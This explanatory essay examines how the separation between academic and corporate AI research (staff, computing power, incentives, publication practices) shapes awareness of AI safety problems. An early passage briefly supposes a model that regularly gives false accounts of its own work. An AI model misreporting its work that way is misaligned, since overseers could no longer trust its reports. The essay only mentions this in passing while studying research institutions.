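# The gap between academic AI research and corporate AI developers, and its effect on safety awareness

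## The two communities and how they separated

Artificial intelligence (AI) research takes place mainly in universities and public institutes, and in companies that sell AI products. Companies now build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, while university researchers still write most of the papers. This division matters for safety because people can worry only about failures they have seen, read about or imagined, and those are rather different for a doctoral student at a university and an engineer who trains large models for a living.

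### Who is on which side

Academic AI research is done at universities and public institutes, where success is judged mostly by peer review, citations and grants. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and analyse images. An AI startup is a young company that uses investors' money to build AI models or products. Most startups never train a model near the frontier, but a few have grown into frontier companies. DeepMind began as a London startup in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, while Anthropic was founded in 2021. A mixed team is a group of university and company researchers who write a paper together.

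Many people fit none of these descriptions. METR, a non-profit in California, measures what new models can do, but doesn't sell models or grant degrees. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar testing as part of a government. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is a non-profit that trains its own models. Other people have two jobs. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* reported in 2018 that Yann LeCun spent 80% of his time as Facebook's chief AI scientist while remaining a professor at New York University. Counts of "academia" and "industry" therefore depend on how such people are classified.

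### Safety awareness, and two ideas from the study of science

Safety awareness, as used here, requires evidence of a risk, concepts for discussing it, and a readiness to treat it as a reason to act. People can worry about AI, or have one or two of these, without having all three. An engineer may see a model give false accounts of its own work every week and, without a concept of deception, classify them all as bugs. A philosopher may have a refined concept of deception but not know whether any existing system engages in it. A research group may have both the evidence and the concept, publish a careful paper, and consider the matter finished because nobody's job in the group depends on what happens next.

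Sociologists of science have two ideas that help explain why whole communities differ in this way. Robert Merton described four ideals that scientists profess, known as the Mertonian norms: they share their results, judge claims by impersonal standards, keep their own interests out of their work, and doubt every claim systematically. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities draw their authority from practices like these, which make a claim trustworthy beyond the person who advances it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, follows such practices. Its referees don't know whose paper they are reading, and it publishes every submission online with the referees' reports, including the papers it rejects. Company scientists also submit to ICLR, so the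 norms extend beyond universities. But their employers have an interest in the results, which conflicts with the norm of keeping interests out of the work.

The other idea is the epistemic culture, a community's shared habits for deciding what counts as evidence and which questions are respectable. Karin Knorr Cetina developed it by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists. Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, gave Axios an example closer to AI. An academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while a researcher at a social network might ask whether people who post sad things go on to use the product for longer. DeDeo was a critic of corporate laboratories and chose his example accordingly, but both questions are scientific, even if each would seem a little odd in the other setting.

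### The separation in numbers

In the early 2000s, universities and companies each did about half of AI research, according to Eastwood's *Study*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. An early sign of change came in 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a startup that had grown out of his laboratory and joined the company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The year before, the three had won an image recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network that made far fewer errors than earlier methods. In 2015, Uber hired away much of Carnegie Mellon's robotics laboratory.

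A widely quoted source on the scale of the separation is a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. They looked at the inputs and outputs of AI research. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* lists the inputs as computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. The figures below appear in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a policy essay on the same research.

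| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, by first employer | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

The row on PhDs covers only North American graduates, who numbered just 219 in 2020 according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. By the same counts, industry's share was already about 49% in 2010, so a large part of the climb from 21% came before AlexNet, the contest for star researchers, and large language models. For comparison, life-science companies hired between 30% and 40% of new PhDs in their field over the same years.

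A researcher's first job doesn't show where they work later. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed whole careers by matching people who had published AI papers to employment records at the US Census Bureau, which covered 42,000 researchers over two decades. Employment records include scientists who join a company and stop publishing, whom studies based on publications lose track of. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

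Pay moved even further apart, at least at the top. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The best-paid 1% in universities earned $301,000 and $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to roughly $1.5 million, and is probably wider still because the records leave out unexercised stock options. Average academic pay fell by 22% in real terms. Akcigit and colleagues attribute some of that fall to a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in the sample, so a typical professor's pay did not necessarily fall that much.

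The share who worked at frontier AI companies must have been far smaller than 68%, because "industry" in this study means any main employer outside colleges, universities and certain training schools, including hospitals and non-profits. Researchers over 45 who left universities, for example, tended to go into health care. The

 study also counts anyone who publishes mostly in AI or a neighbouring field, such as data science or mathematical optimisation, as an "AI researcher".

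Akcigit and colleagues also report that young researchers increasingly went to large, old firms rather than startups, with a jump after 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They count a firm as large and old once it reaches twenty years and a thousand employees. Going by founding dates, Google turned twenty in 2018, and Facebook was younger than that throughout the data. Some of the jump could therefore come from Google being reclassified as an old firm. This does not affect the broader finding that people left for big technology companies, but it makes the contrast with startups less certain.

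In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) find a similar pattern in different data. They tracked about 150,000 computer scientists worldwide through online career profiles. Among those with a PhD, the share in academia three years after graduation fell from around 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020, while the share at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%.

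ICLR publishes its rejections, so Miserocchi and colleagues could compare first-time authors whose papers were accepted with those whose papers received similar referee scores but were rejected. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Academic peer review, which Merton's admirers would call organised scepticism, therefore also gives the largest technology companies a free way to find recruits.

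In the Stanford HAI data, industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024. Over those two years, the number hired by universities rose from 79 to 145, while the number hired by companies rose only from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI takes this as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain", and some skepticism about the phrase is warranted. Still, two years is a short period, and the ICLR evidence suggests that companies recruit heavily among people who have already started an academic career, so at least some of the 145 will probably have left universities by 2030.

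### The compute divide

Even if the reversal lasts and universities win back half of each year's graduates, those graduates will join departments that cannot train a frontier model. The gap in computing power between companies and universities, often called the compute divide, has been much harder to close than the gap in staff.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured the gap between industry and academia indirectly, by comparing the size of their models on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In 2021 the average industry model was 29 times as large as the average academic one. That figure is dated and covers only one kind of task, but nobody outside the companies can properly update it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models. Spending shows a similar gap. Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, about as much as US federal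 agencies outside the Department of Defense spent on all AI research in 2021. In Canada, academic demand for the chips that train AI models has grown 25-fold since 2013, and Brookings reports that the national computing platform could meet only about 20% of it in recent years. Several governments now give academics computing power, though they spend far less on it than the companies do.

As a result, companies now build most notable AI models. Of the 95 in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, 87 came from industry, five from companies and universities together, two from elsewhere and one from a university. Epoch AI, a research group, selects the models by hand, so the list reflects what experts consider important rather than everything that exists, but no plausible change to the selection would raise the number from universities alone from one to thirty.

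Publishing has moved in the opposite direction. Academics produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and industry produced 11.5%. Among the hundred most-cited AI papers of each year, the number from industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. These figures mean that the people who write most of the literature on AI are largely not the people who build the leading systems. Readers who know the field through its journals are therefore reading authors who mostly could not have built those systems.

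### How the view of risk moved with the machines

This separation matters for safety mainly because how well people can see a model's faults depends on where they work. Following a single model from training to use is the easiest way to see why.

Training a leading model can take more than a hundred days, and during that time only people with access to the company's computers can examine it or notice if it starts behaving strangely. Staff then test versions that the public will never use, including versions without the safeguards that engineers add before release. The company's employees may therefore know how a model behaves without safeguards, while everyone else sees only the released version, with safeguards in place.

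Then people start using it. Many models reach the public only through an interface that takes in a request and sends back an answer; this was the most common arrangement in 2025, for 45 of the 95 notable models. An outside researcher can send requests and study the answers. The company can keep a record of everybody's requests, and for rare failures the difference is enormous. If a failure happens with probability *p* in each exchange, and the exchanges are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* exchanges is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take a failure that occurs once in a million exchanges. An academic team that tests 10,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 1% chance of ever seeing it. A service that handles 100 million exchanges a day will produce about a hundred cases daily. (The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is extreme.)

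The last question is why the model failed. A researcher would like to change something in the training and see whether the fault goes away. That takes training code, data and a great deal of computing power, and the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release their training code. Thompson told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, but that building models costs money. Know-how is also unevenly spread. Much of the skill of training large models has never been written down, so it moves when people move. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that researchers who leave for industry then publish about 65% fewer papers a year, compared with researchers who change jobs within academia.

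Whoever trains and runs a model is in a position to see its failures first, but may not notice them. To find a hundred failures among 100 million exchanges, someone has to search the logs with an idea of what to look for, and then be willing to report what they find. Outsiders can also test for specific problems rather than sample at random. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested commercial facial-recognition systems and demonstrated gender and racial bias in their results. They didn't need the training code to do this, only the idea that the systems might work worse for some people than for others, and a way to check. Their study is also a good example of what academic and corporate researchers can do together.

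The compute divide hurts some kinds of safety research much more than others. It hardly affects research on whether a released product treats people unequally or how it affects a classroom, but makes it nearly impossible to study how a dangerous tendency arises during training at the frontier. Chesterman and Loy think that universities should stop trying to compete at the technological frontier and should act as evaluators and as a counterweight to private interests. This seems right, but evaluators need access to models, and the companies decide how much access they get to the leading ones.

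### What companies give back

Companies have also contributed substantially to academic research. Meta and Google developed PyTorch and TensorFlow, which a large share of academics now use to build their own models, and released both for free. Google's researchers published the transformer openly. Thompson, whose figures critics of industry often quote, told Eastwood that industry's research lead "isn't something to vilify", since it brings cheaper and better products. His group at MIT lists Microsoft, IBM and Accenture among its funders, so companies have helped pay for research on industry's dominance.

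A model's performance also depends on more than its size. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Matching Grok 4 on several benchmarks is far from matching it in general. But researchers can study many safety questions without the largest model, and some developers let anyone download their models and examine them directly.

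People also move in both directions. In the Census data, about 70% of the researchers who left universities were still in industry five years later, but a sizeable minority were not. Those who return to a university bring some knowledge of how a company works. Working in both places at once should, in principle, be even better, but academics argued publicly in 2018 about whether it is.

Facebook had an arrangement it called dual affiliation, in which professors divided their time between a university and the company's laboratory. It had hired at least a dozen AI researchers this way, and said that it avoided taking too many from any single faculty. Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, and two other computer scientists argued in a blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" that the arrangement harmed students and held back research. Jitendra Malik, another Berkeley professor, had joined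 Facebook's laboratory earlier that year and still advised students at the university. He told Axios that researchers there chose their own topics, spent less time seeking grants, and were free to publish results that made the company look bad. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was less sure, because people in a corporate laboratory also answer to the corporation. He suggested that professors split their time evenly instead of giving the company 80%.

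Recht's side seems to have been right about students, since a professor who is away four days in five will not supervise much. Malik's claim matters more for safety awareness. If it held generally, professors with two jobs would be close to ideal witnesses, able to see inside a company and talk about it outside. But Malik was a recent recruit describing one laboratory, at a time when the leading companies still published much of their best work. Holding two jobs has become more common since then. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in the years before. Not all of those second jobs were at AI companies, but the records leave out most consulting fees, so the number of academics paid by someone outside the university is certainly higher than the records show.

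## What universities, companies and startups reward

Universities and companies value different work, so a professor employed by both faces two sets of expectations. Most researchers have only one employer and soon learn what it rewards. These rewards affect whether anyone looks for safety problems and whether anyone else hears about them. The effect depends on what a researcher has to produce, who judges it and how quickly, and what happens to someone who reports bad news.

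Suppose a medical chatbot gives worse advice to patients who make spelling mistakes. Discovering this would have very different effects on the careers of a doctoral student, an engineer at the company that sells the chatbot, and the founder of a startup that builds on it.

### Universities pay in publications

The sociologists of science Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described an academic career as a cycle of credibility. A scientist publishes to gain a reputation, uses it to win grants and posts, and uses those to publish again. Work that never becomes a publication drops out of the cycle. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites later research which found that even in fields with strong ties to industry, universities and grant bodies tended to overlook software and other technical products, including when researchers considered them necessary.

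Other academics, mainly referees and hiring committees, judge academic researchers' work. Some people in industry also admire their ideal of research. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, lectured Elon Musk on Twitter that research is scientific only if other people can reproduce it, which requires publishing it in enough detail after reviewers have checked it. Houssard takes this as a fairly explicit statement of Merton's norms by a man who also symbolises the field's move into industry.

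This system works well, up to a point, for the doctoral student with the chatbot. She can publish without anyone's permission, and a surprising result about a well-known product could win her citations and a job. But she is rewarded when referees accept the paper, and her career hardly depends on whether the company then repairs the chatbot. Checking a year later whether the repair worked would probably make a weak second paper, because referees look for novelty. She would get even less credit for maintaining her test so that others can run it on every new chatbot.

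### Are academics adopting industry's habits?

Sociologists have argued since the 1990s about whether this academic system is giving way to another. In 1994 Michael Gibbons and colleagues called the traditional arrangement, in which academics choose their own questions and judge one another's answers, "Mode 1". They thought "Mode 2" was replacing it. In Mode 2, people from universities, companies and governments work together on a practical problem and all have a say in what counts as a good solution. Gibbons and colleagues recommended this change as well as describing it, and critics complained that they had little evidence for such a radical claim.

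Other researchers found that academics who worked with companies worked hard to defend their independence. Some used a company's resources for their own research, some took out patents to stop companies from exploiting their results, and some reused data from a joint project for purely academic work. Kelly Moore, Scott Frickel and colleagues took a position in between, which they called asymmetrical convergence. They argued that universities and companies grow more alike, but companies get most of the benefit.

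AI is a hard test of the belief in academic independence, because universities have lost many people to companies and have little computing power of their own. If Mode 2 has taken hold in any field, it should have done so in AI, and a university team's papers should be difficult to tell from a company team's.

Houssard looked for signs of this in 9,253 papers from Papers with Code, a website that listed AI papers with their code. The papers covered four fields: natural language processing (3,272 papers); computer vision (2,308); classifiers, which sort things into categories (2,200); and expert systems, an older and declining approach (1,473). Most first appeared as preprints, which authors post online before a journal accepts them. Houssard sorted the papers by their authors' employers and tracked what happened to them.

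| | University teams | Mixed teams | Company teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 79.5% | 15.5% | 5.1% |
| Share formally published | 23.2% | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| Average time from preprint to publication | 1.0 years | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |

University teams were about five times as likely as company teams to take a paper to formal publication. When company authors did publish, they favoured a few prestigious outlets. University authors were overrepresented in low-ranked journals, including predatory ones, which charge authors and do little or no reviewing. This fits the pressure on academics to "publish or perish", because they need the publication itself, whereas company scientists can often stop at the preprint.

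The difference in speed is less certain. Papers with at least one company author took about ten weeks longer than purely academic ones, a gap that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. But when Houssard separated the three groups, the differences were not statistically significant by the usual standard. At the rates in the table, no more than about 22 papers by company teams were formally published, so the average for those teams is not very reliable.

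Houssard also measured how widely each group spread its work over different topics, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is topic *i*'s share of a group's papers. The score H is higher when a group spreads its papers evenly over many topics than when it concentrates on a few. If 50% of a group's papers are on one topic, 30% on another and 20% on a third, then with natural logarithms H = 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03. If the split is 80%, 10% and 10%, H = 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.64. Raising *e* to the power of H converts the score into an equivalent number of equally popular topics, about 2.8 for the first group and 1.9 for the second, though both groups work on three.

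A larger set of papers usually covers more topics, so Houssard repeatedly drew random samples of equal size and averaged the scores. University papers covered a wider range of topics in all four fields. Papers with a company author also combined topics more conventionally, and mixed teams resembled company teams much more than university teams in this respect.

Houssard concludes that a single company author is enough to pull a team's topics towards industry's interests. That may be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because an academic who already works on something commercially useful is more likely to find a company co-author and might have written much the same paper without one.

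Company teams documented the software behind their papers more thoroughly than academic teams did, and gave more examples of how to use it. This matters for safety research because a test for dangerous behaviour is much more useful if people outside the team can run it. Among the most popular projects, those with company authors had about 29 substantial contributors on average, compared with 17 for purely academic ones. Academics maintained their software about as well as companies did, and answered users' reports of problems slightly faster.

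Mode 2 hasn't taken over, since purely academic papers still look quite different from company papers. Houssard thinks the mixed teams fit asymmetrical convergence, because their academics seem to give up some of their own habits in return for resources and success. The evidence is weaker for the asymmetry than for the convergence. Mixed papers did well on academic citations as well as on popularity among programmers, so their academic authors got plenty of what universities reward. The evidence for convergence is also limited, because convergence is a change over time and Houssard compared groups of papers without tracking how each group changed from year to year.

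The sample also contains only papers whose authors shared their code, so it leaves out companies' most secret work. Houssard dropped large numbers of papers whose authors' employers were unclear, and counted researchers at non-profit organisations as academics. The publication rate for university teams also looks low for a field that publishes so much at conferences. The database may not link many preprints to their conference versions, and if company authors rely on conferences more than academics do, this would exaggerate the gap between their publication rates.

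Houssard also did not count papers about safety. A narrower range of topics could leave out awkward questions about a company's products, or it could concentrate effort on a few urgent ones. The figures do suggest that an academic who takes on a company co-author to get access to the company's computers will probably work on a question that also interests the company.

### Companies pay for launches

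Researchers who move from a university to a company write far fewer papers, as described earlier. Akcigit and colleagues find that they produce about six times as many patents a year as researchers who change jobs within academia, although their chance of patenting anything at all rises by only 6 percentage points. Their earnings rise by 63% relative to the same comparison group, which gives them a strong incentive to learn the new employer's priorities.

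Most staff at a technology company put the product first. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Their job was to find harms such as racial bias before a product reached the public. They said engineers and product managers were usually friendly and often keen to help, but had no time when a launch date was near.

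Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection disrupts the schedule most. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president would defend a team that delayed someone else's launch, because nobody at the top gained anything by doing so. Few ethics staff could delay a product themselves, so they learned to sell their advice. One of them hardly ever used the words "ethics" or "fairness" with engineers, and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product.

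Companies also set numerical targets, typically by choosing a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and rewarding teams for raising it. Avoided harm is much harder to measure. A doctoral student with the pseudonym James had interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged, where he was asked to measure the benefits of slowing them down a little for safety. He said his team could convince people only by proving that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, and he never saw evidence that strong. Other ethics staff gave engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, and the engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%. The question was sensible for people who work to targets, but the ethics staff often had no answer.

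James also had three bosses during his three-month internship. Technology companies reorganise often to stay flexible. This is harder on ethics staff than on most people, because they depend on personal relationships to get anything done and have to rebuild them after each reorganisation.

Ali and colleagues use the term "decoupling" for when a company's stated policy, daily practice and results diverge. This can happen without "ethics washing", the common accusation that companies exaggerate their interest in ethics for the sake of their reputation. A company can publish sincere principles and hire sincere people, but give those people no power over a launch. Whether it fixes a particular problem then depends on whether the right people on the right team happen to care.

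A director at a large technology company told an interviewer that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He either hadn't seen the published evidence or didn't consider it a problem. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about their companies' ethics teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard that their company had such a team.

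The engineer who discovers the chatbot's problem with spelling therefore has to use her own time and goodwill to get it fixed. Fixing it delays the launch and may hurt her team's numbers, but if she fails and patients later come to harm, she will have known about the problem. Dave (a pseudonym), who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he could see himself having to become a whistleblower without any protection. Staff from marginalised groups said that they felt the pressure more. Some had experienced discrimination and felt obliged to speak up, and they faced more hostility when they did. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, co-author of the facial-recognition study described earlier, and took her departure from Google in 2020 as a warning.

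Fewer than one in six of the people Ali and colleagues contacted gave an interview. Those with grievances may have been more willing to talk, but many who declined did so because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the most damaging stories may be missing. The study dates from around 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and is mostly about fairness rather than the dangerous capabilities that frontier AI companies now test for.

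Newer research suggests that some of this has improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work with AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, that companies have made the work more professional and routine, and that guidelines and software tools for it are more common. Practitioners still often lack training and support from their organisations. In terms of the previous section's definition of safety awareness, company staff have gained evidence and concepts faster than the ability to act.

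Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed, so they are not outsiders. Still, the review shows how one-sided this literature is. Academics helped write 87% of the studies and company researchers about 20%, most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Knowledge of safety work inside companies therefore comes mainly from what employees were willing to tell academics.

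*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers, whose influence over decisions was clear in the interviews by Ali and colleagues. About 80% of them reported at least one responsible practice in their use of generative AI. Some 43% had taken ethics training and 38% had asked about the limitations of the data or the model, but only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Product managers would often leave such testing to specialists, so the 14% figure is less alarming than it looks. Still, the more common practices are inexpensive and unlikely to delay a launch, while audits and adversarial testing are the most likely to reveal a reason to postpone one.

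### Startups have to please everyone at once

Startup founders need to raise money from investors and customers before their existing money runs out. Some must also satisfy regulators, and many trained as scientists and want to meet scientific standards. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) asked 23 people at 20 young American AI startups how they dealt with these demands. Seven worked in healthcare, six in business analytics, and the rest in fields ranging from fitness to agriculture.

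Many of these entrepreneurs said they took scientific rigour seriously. They selected their data carefully, and one had asked academic collaborators to check independently that the company's models worked on new cases. Investors were less interested in rigour. When two founders described the science behind their products in pitches, investors dismissed the products as "science projects" or "high school projects". The founders said most investors couldn't judge the technology but were terrified of missing the next big company.

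Winecoff and Watkins describe the founders' reactions using a scale by the management scholar Christine Oliver. At one end, organisations do what others expect of them. Further along, they compromise or pretend to comply, which Oliver calls concealment. At the other end, they openly refuse or try to control the people who are pressuring them.

Concealment was common. Founders marketed their products as "AI" while privately thinking the word meant very little, and they complained about competitors who did the same with less justification. Some also used accuracy figures to conceal weak performance. One said that outsiders wanted to see at least 90%, so if a model fell short, the company could switch from "top 3" accuracy to "top 5". Top 3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the model's three best guesses. A model with 84% top 3 accuracy might have 92% top 5 accuracy,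 so the company could advertise the higher figure without changing the model.

Another founder had trained models on varied data so that they would work for more kinds of people. Competitors who used more uniform data got higher scores, so his company looked worse in direct comparisons even though its work was better. This is perhaps the most worrying story in the interviews, because customers would have been safer with his product but could not see this and were inclined to buy the other one.

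Some founders did refuse to conform. One filled the company's website with scientific references, against marketers' advice, and thought that this attracted better early customers. Another turned down clients' requests on ethical grounds. Several avoided venture capital, in some cases because they expected investors to demand publicity and rapid growth. Five used crowdfunding, which gave investors little direct control. Oliver's theory predicts open refusal where the consequences are minor, and AI was already so popular with investors that some founders could be selective about funding. One of them acknowledged that being able to decline money was a luxury.

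Founders also had mixed views of regulation. They generally supported privacy law because they agreed with its purpose. They saw the point of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, but found its process expensive and unpredictable. One said the burden had helped push her company away from AI products she believed could save lives, towards something more profitable and less useful. Others looked for grey areas or loopholes, and tried to establish credibility by publishing their methods and results in academic journals or in papers they released themselves. A published paper can thus substitute for a regulator's approval, although referees read a description of the product and don't test it. One founder pointed out that FDA approval was still worth having, because customers trusted it more than statistics.

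Our imaginary founder could therefore make good money from fixing the spelling problem. If hospitals understand the difference, she can sell the repaired chatbot as more reliable than its rivals. Several real founders thought about racial bias this way, believing that a product that worked for everyone would sell to more people. Others knew about racial bias in algorithms but considered it irrelevant to their product, or important only in areas like healthcare and finance. How much a startup earns from a safety finding depends heavily on whether its customers can recognise one.

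All of this comes from the founders themselves, who call their marketing hype and their engineering rigorous, and they may be overrating the engineering. Winecoff and Watkins did not inspect anyone's models, and they say their sample is too small to represent AI startups in general.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports interviews with people who build software with AI components. When asked about "AI safety", they talked about false answers, leaks of private data, bias and unreliable performance, not the future of humanity. That's a reasonable way to divide the work if somebody further up the supply chain handles the larger risks, but a small firm has little way of knowing whether anybody does.

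Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, drew 14 requirements from the European Union's AI Act and held a workshop where a startup's developers worked out how to meet them. The startup makes software for training and supporting industrial workers, and has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers is both a researcher and the startup's AI governance officer. The Act did not class the startup's products as high-risk, so the company was preparing for rules that might apply later.

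The developers welcomed requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and they found that they already met some of the others. They were unenthusiastic about requirements that existed mainly to let someone verify their work, which they saw as box-ticking. This was one workshop at one company, where one of the researchers works, so we can't generalize from it to startups. But the preference is easy to understand, and it makes safety harder to assess, because outsiders need verification to learn whether a system is safe. A developer who cares about users may therefore do good safety work and leave almost no evidence of it for others to check, which is nearly the opposite of what the Mertonian norms prescribe for scientists.

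### Research startups with nothing to sell

In late 2025 Ben Spector, a 25-year-old doctoral student on leave from Stanford, asked investors to fund a new approach to training AI models. He wanted to hire talented young people to work on it, but had no product idea and no plan to make money soon. His company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, a report from the *Wall Street Journal*. It has since raised another $1 billion and still has nothing on sale, Ámbito's *Neolabs* reported in October.

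Investors call companies like this neolabs. Unlike most startups, they put research first and leave the product for later. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded in a two-year period, which together had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% (at most ten) had a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

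Other counts are much higher. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* lists more than 40 neolabs raising $40 billion over three years. The investment firm Leonis Capital counts 119 that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, in a report that 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. All three counts average roughly $0.8 billion to $1 billion per company, so the sources appear to differ more in which companies they include than in how much a typical one raises. Both investment firms have an interest in making the trend look important.

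Because neolabs have no sales, investors judge them by their founders, the people who have agreed to join, and how much other investors are willing to pay, according to Leonis Capital. The firm compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research before they earn anything. A biotechnology company must pass a fixed series of clinical trials, and investors revalue it after each one. The early trials mainly test whether a drug is safe enough to continue with, so a safety result is one of the first things that makes a drug company more valuable or puts it out of business. Neolabs have no such sequence. A neolab that found a serious safety problem in its own model might have no one to report it to and no stage of funding that depended on the finding.

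Some of these companies make safety their purpose. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning a system that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, and that it will keep safety ahead of capability. Singh puts its total reported funding at $8 billion. Because it has no quarterly launches, it should avoid much of what frustrated the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. But outsiders have very little to test until the product exists, so investors are mostly trusting Sutskever. Without users, the company also misses the complaints and odd failures that a popular chatbot produces every day.

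Investors may not stay patient with neolabs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between AI developers could make it harder to put safety first. Neolabs also compete fiercely for investors and staff. Ashu Garg, a partner at the investment firm Foundation Capital, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a neolab whose technology is only slightly better than the alternatives doesn't matter. By that standard, a method that made an existing kind of model somewhat safer would be hard to fund unless it also made the model much more capable.

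Staff also leave quickly. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati co-founded, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Mint reports that investors have since begun to question founders more closely about their motives, including whether they intend to stay for ten years.

Universities lose people to the neolabs as well. Flapping Airplanes seeks out newcomers who would otherwise have started a doctorate or gone into finance, and one of its first 11 employees was an 18-year-old high-school student. Losing potential doctoral students could damage academic safety research more than losing famous professors, because doctoral students do much of the work. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, announced that his own neolab had raised $50 million. Two months later, he told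 the *Wall Street Journal* that he had not seen so much turnover in a decade of teaching, and that it might become harder to train the next generation.

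## What companies publish and what they keep inside

The engineer who discovers the medical chatbot's problem with spelling knows something that academics, hospitals and rival companies would find useful. But people above her decide whether the finding leaves the company, when, and in how much detail.

Some of the people who review corporate research before publication are not scientists. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had begun requiring its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain sensitive topics. It also reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to show its technology in a negative light. A lawyer or press officer reading a draft will reasonably ask how it might hurt the company, which a conference referee has no reason to consider.

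If she gets approval, she can publish in several places. One is the system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, released with the model.

| Outlet | Who checks it first | What it tends to omit | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | The company, then outside referees | Recent results, and details that would help competitors | Researchers on both sides |
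| Preprint | The company | Any independent review | Researchers on both sides |
| Blog post | The company | Full methods and data | Journalists, customers, researchers |
| System card | The company, sometimes with outside testers | The code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | Safety researchers, regulators, business customers |
| Incident report | The company, sometimes with outside investigators | Incidents that nobody noticed or that the company kept quiet | Journalists, governments, security staff |

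Peer-reviewed papers get the most outside checking but take the longest to appear. Houssard found that company teams seldom take a paper through peer review. By the time one is published, the company has probably replaced the chatbot it describes. A system card appears on the day customers start using a model, when a warning is most useful, but the people who write it work for the company that wants to sell the model.

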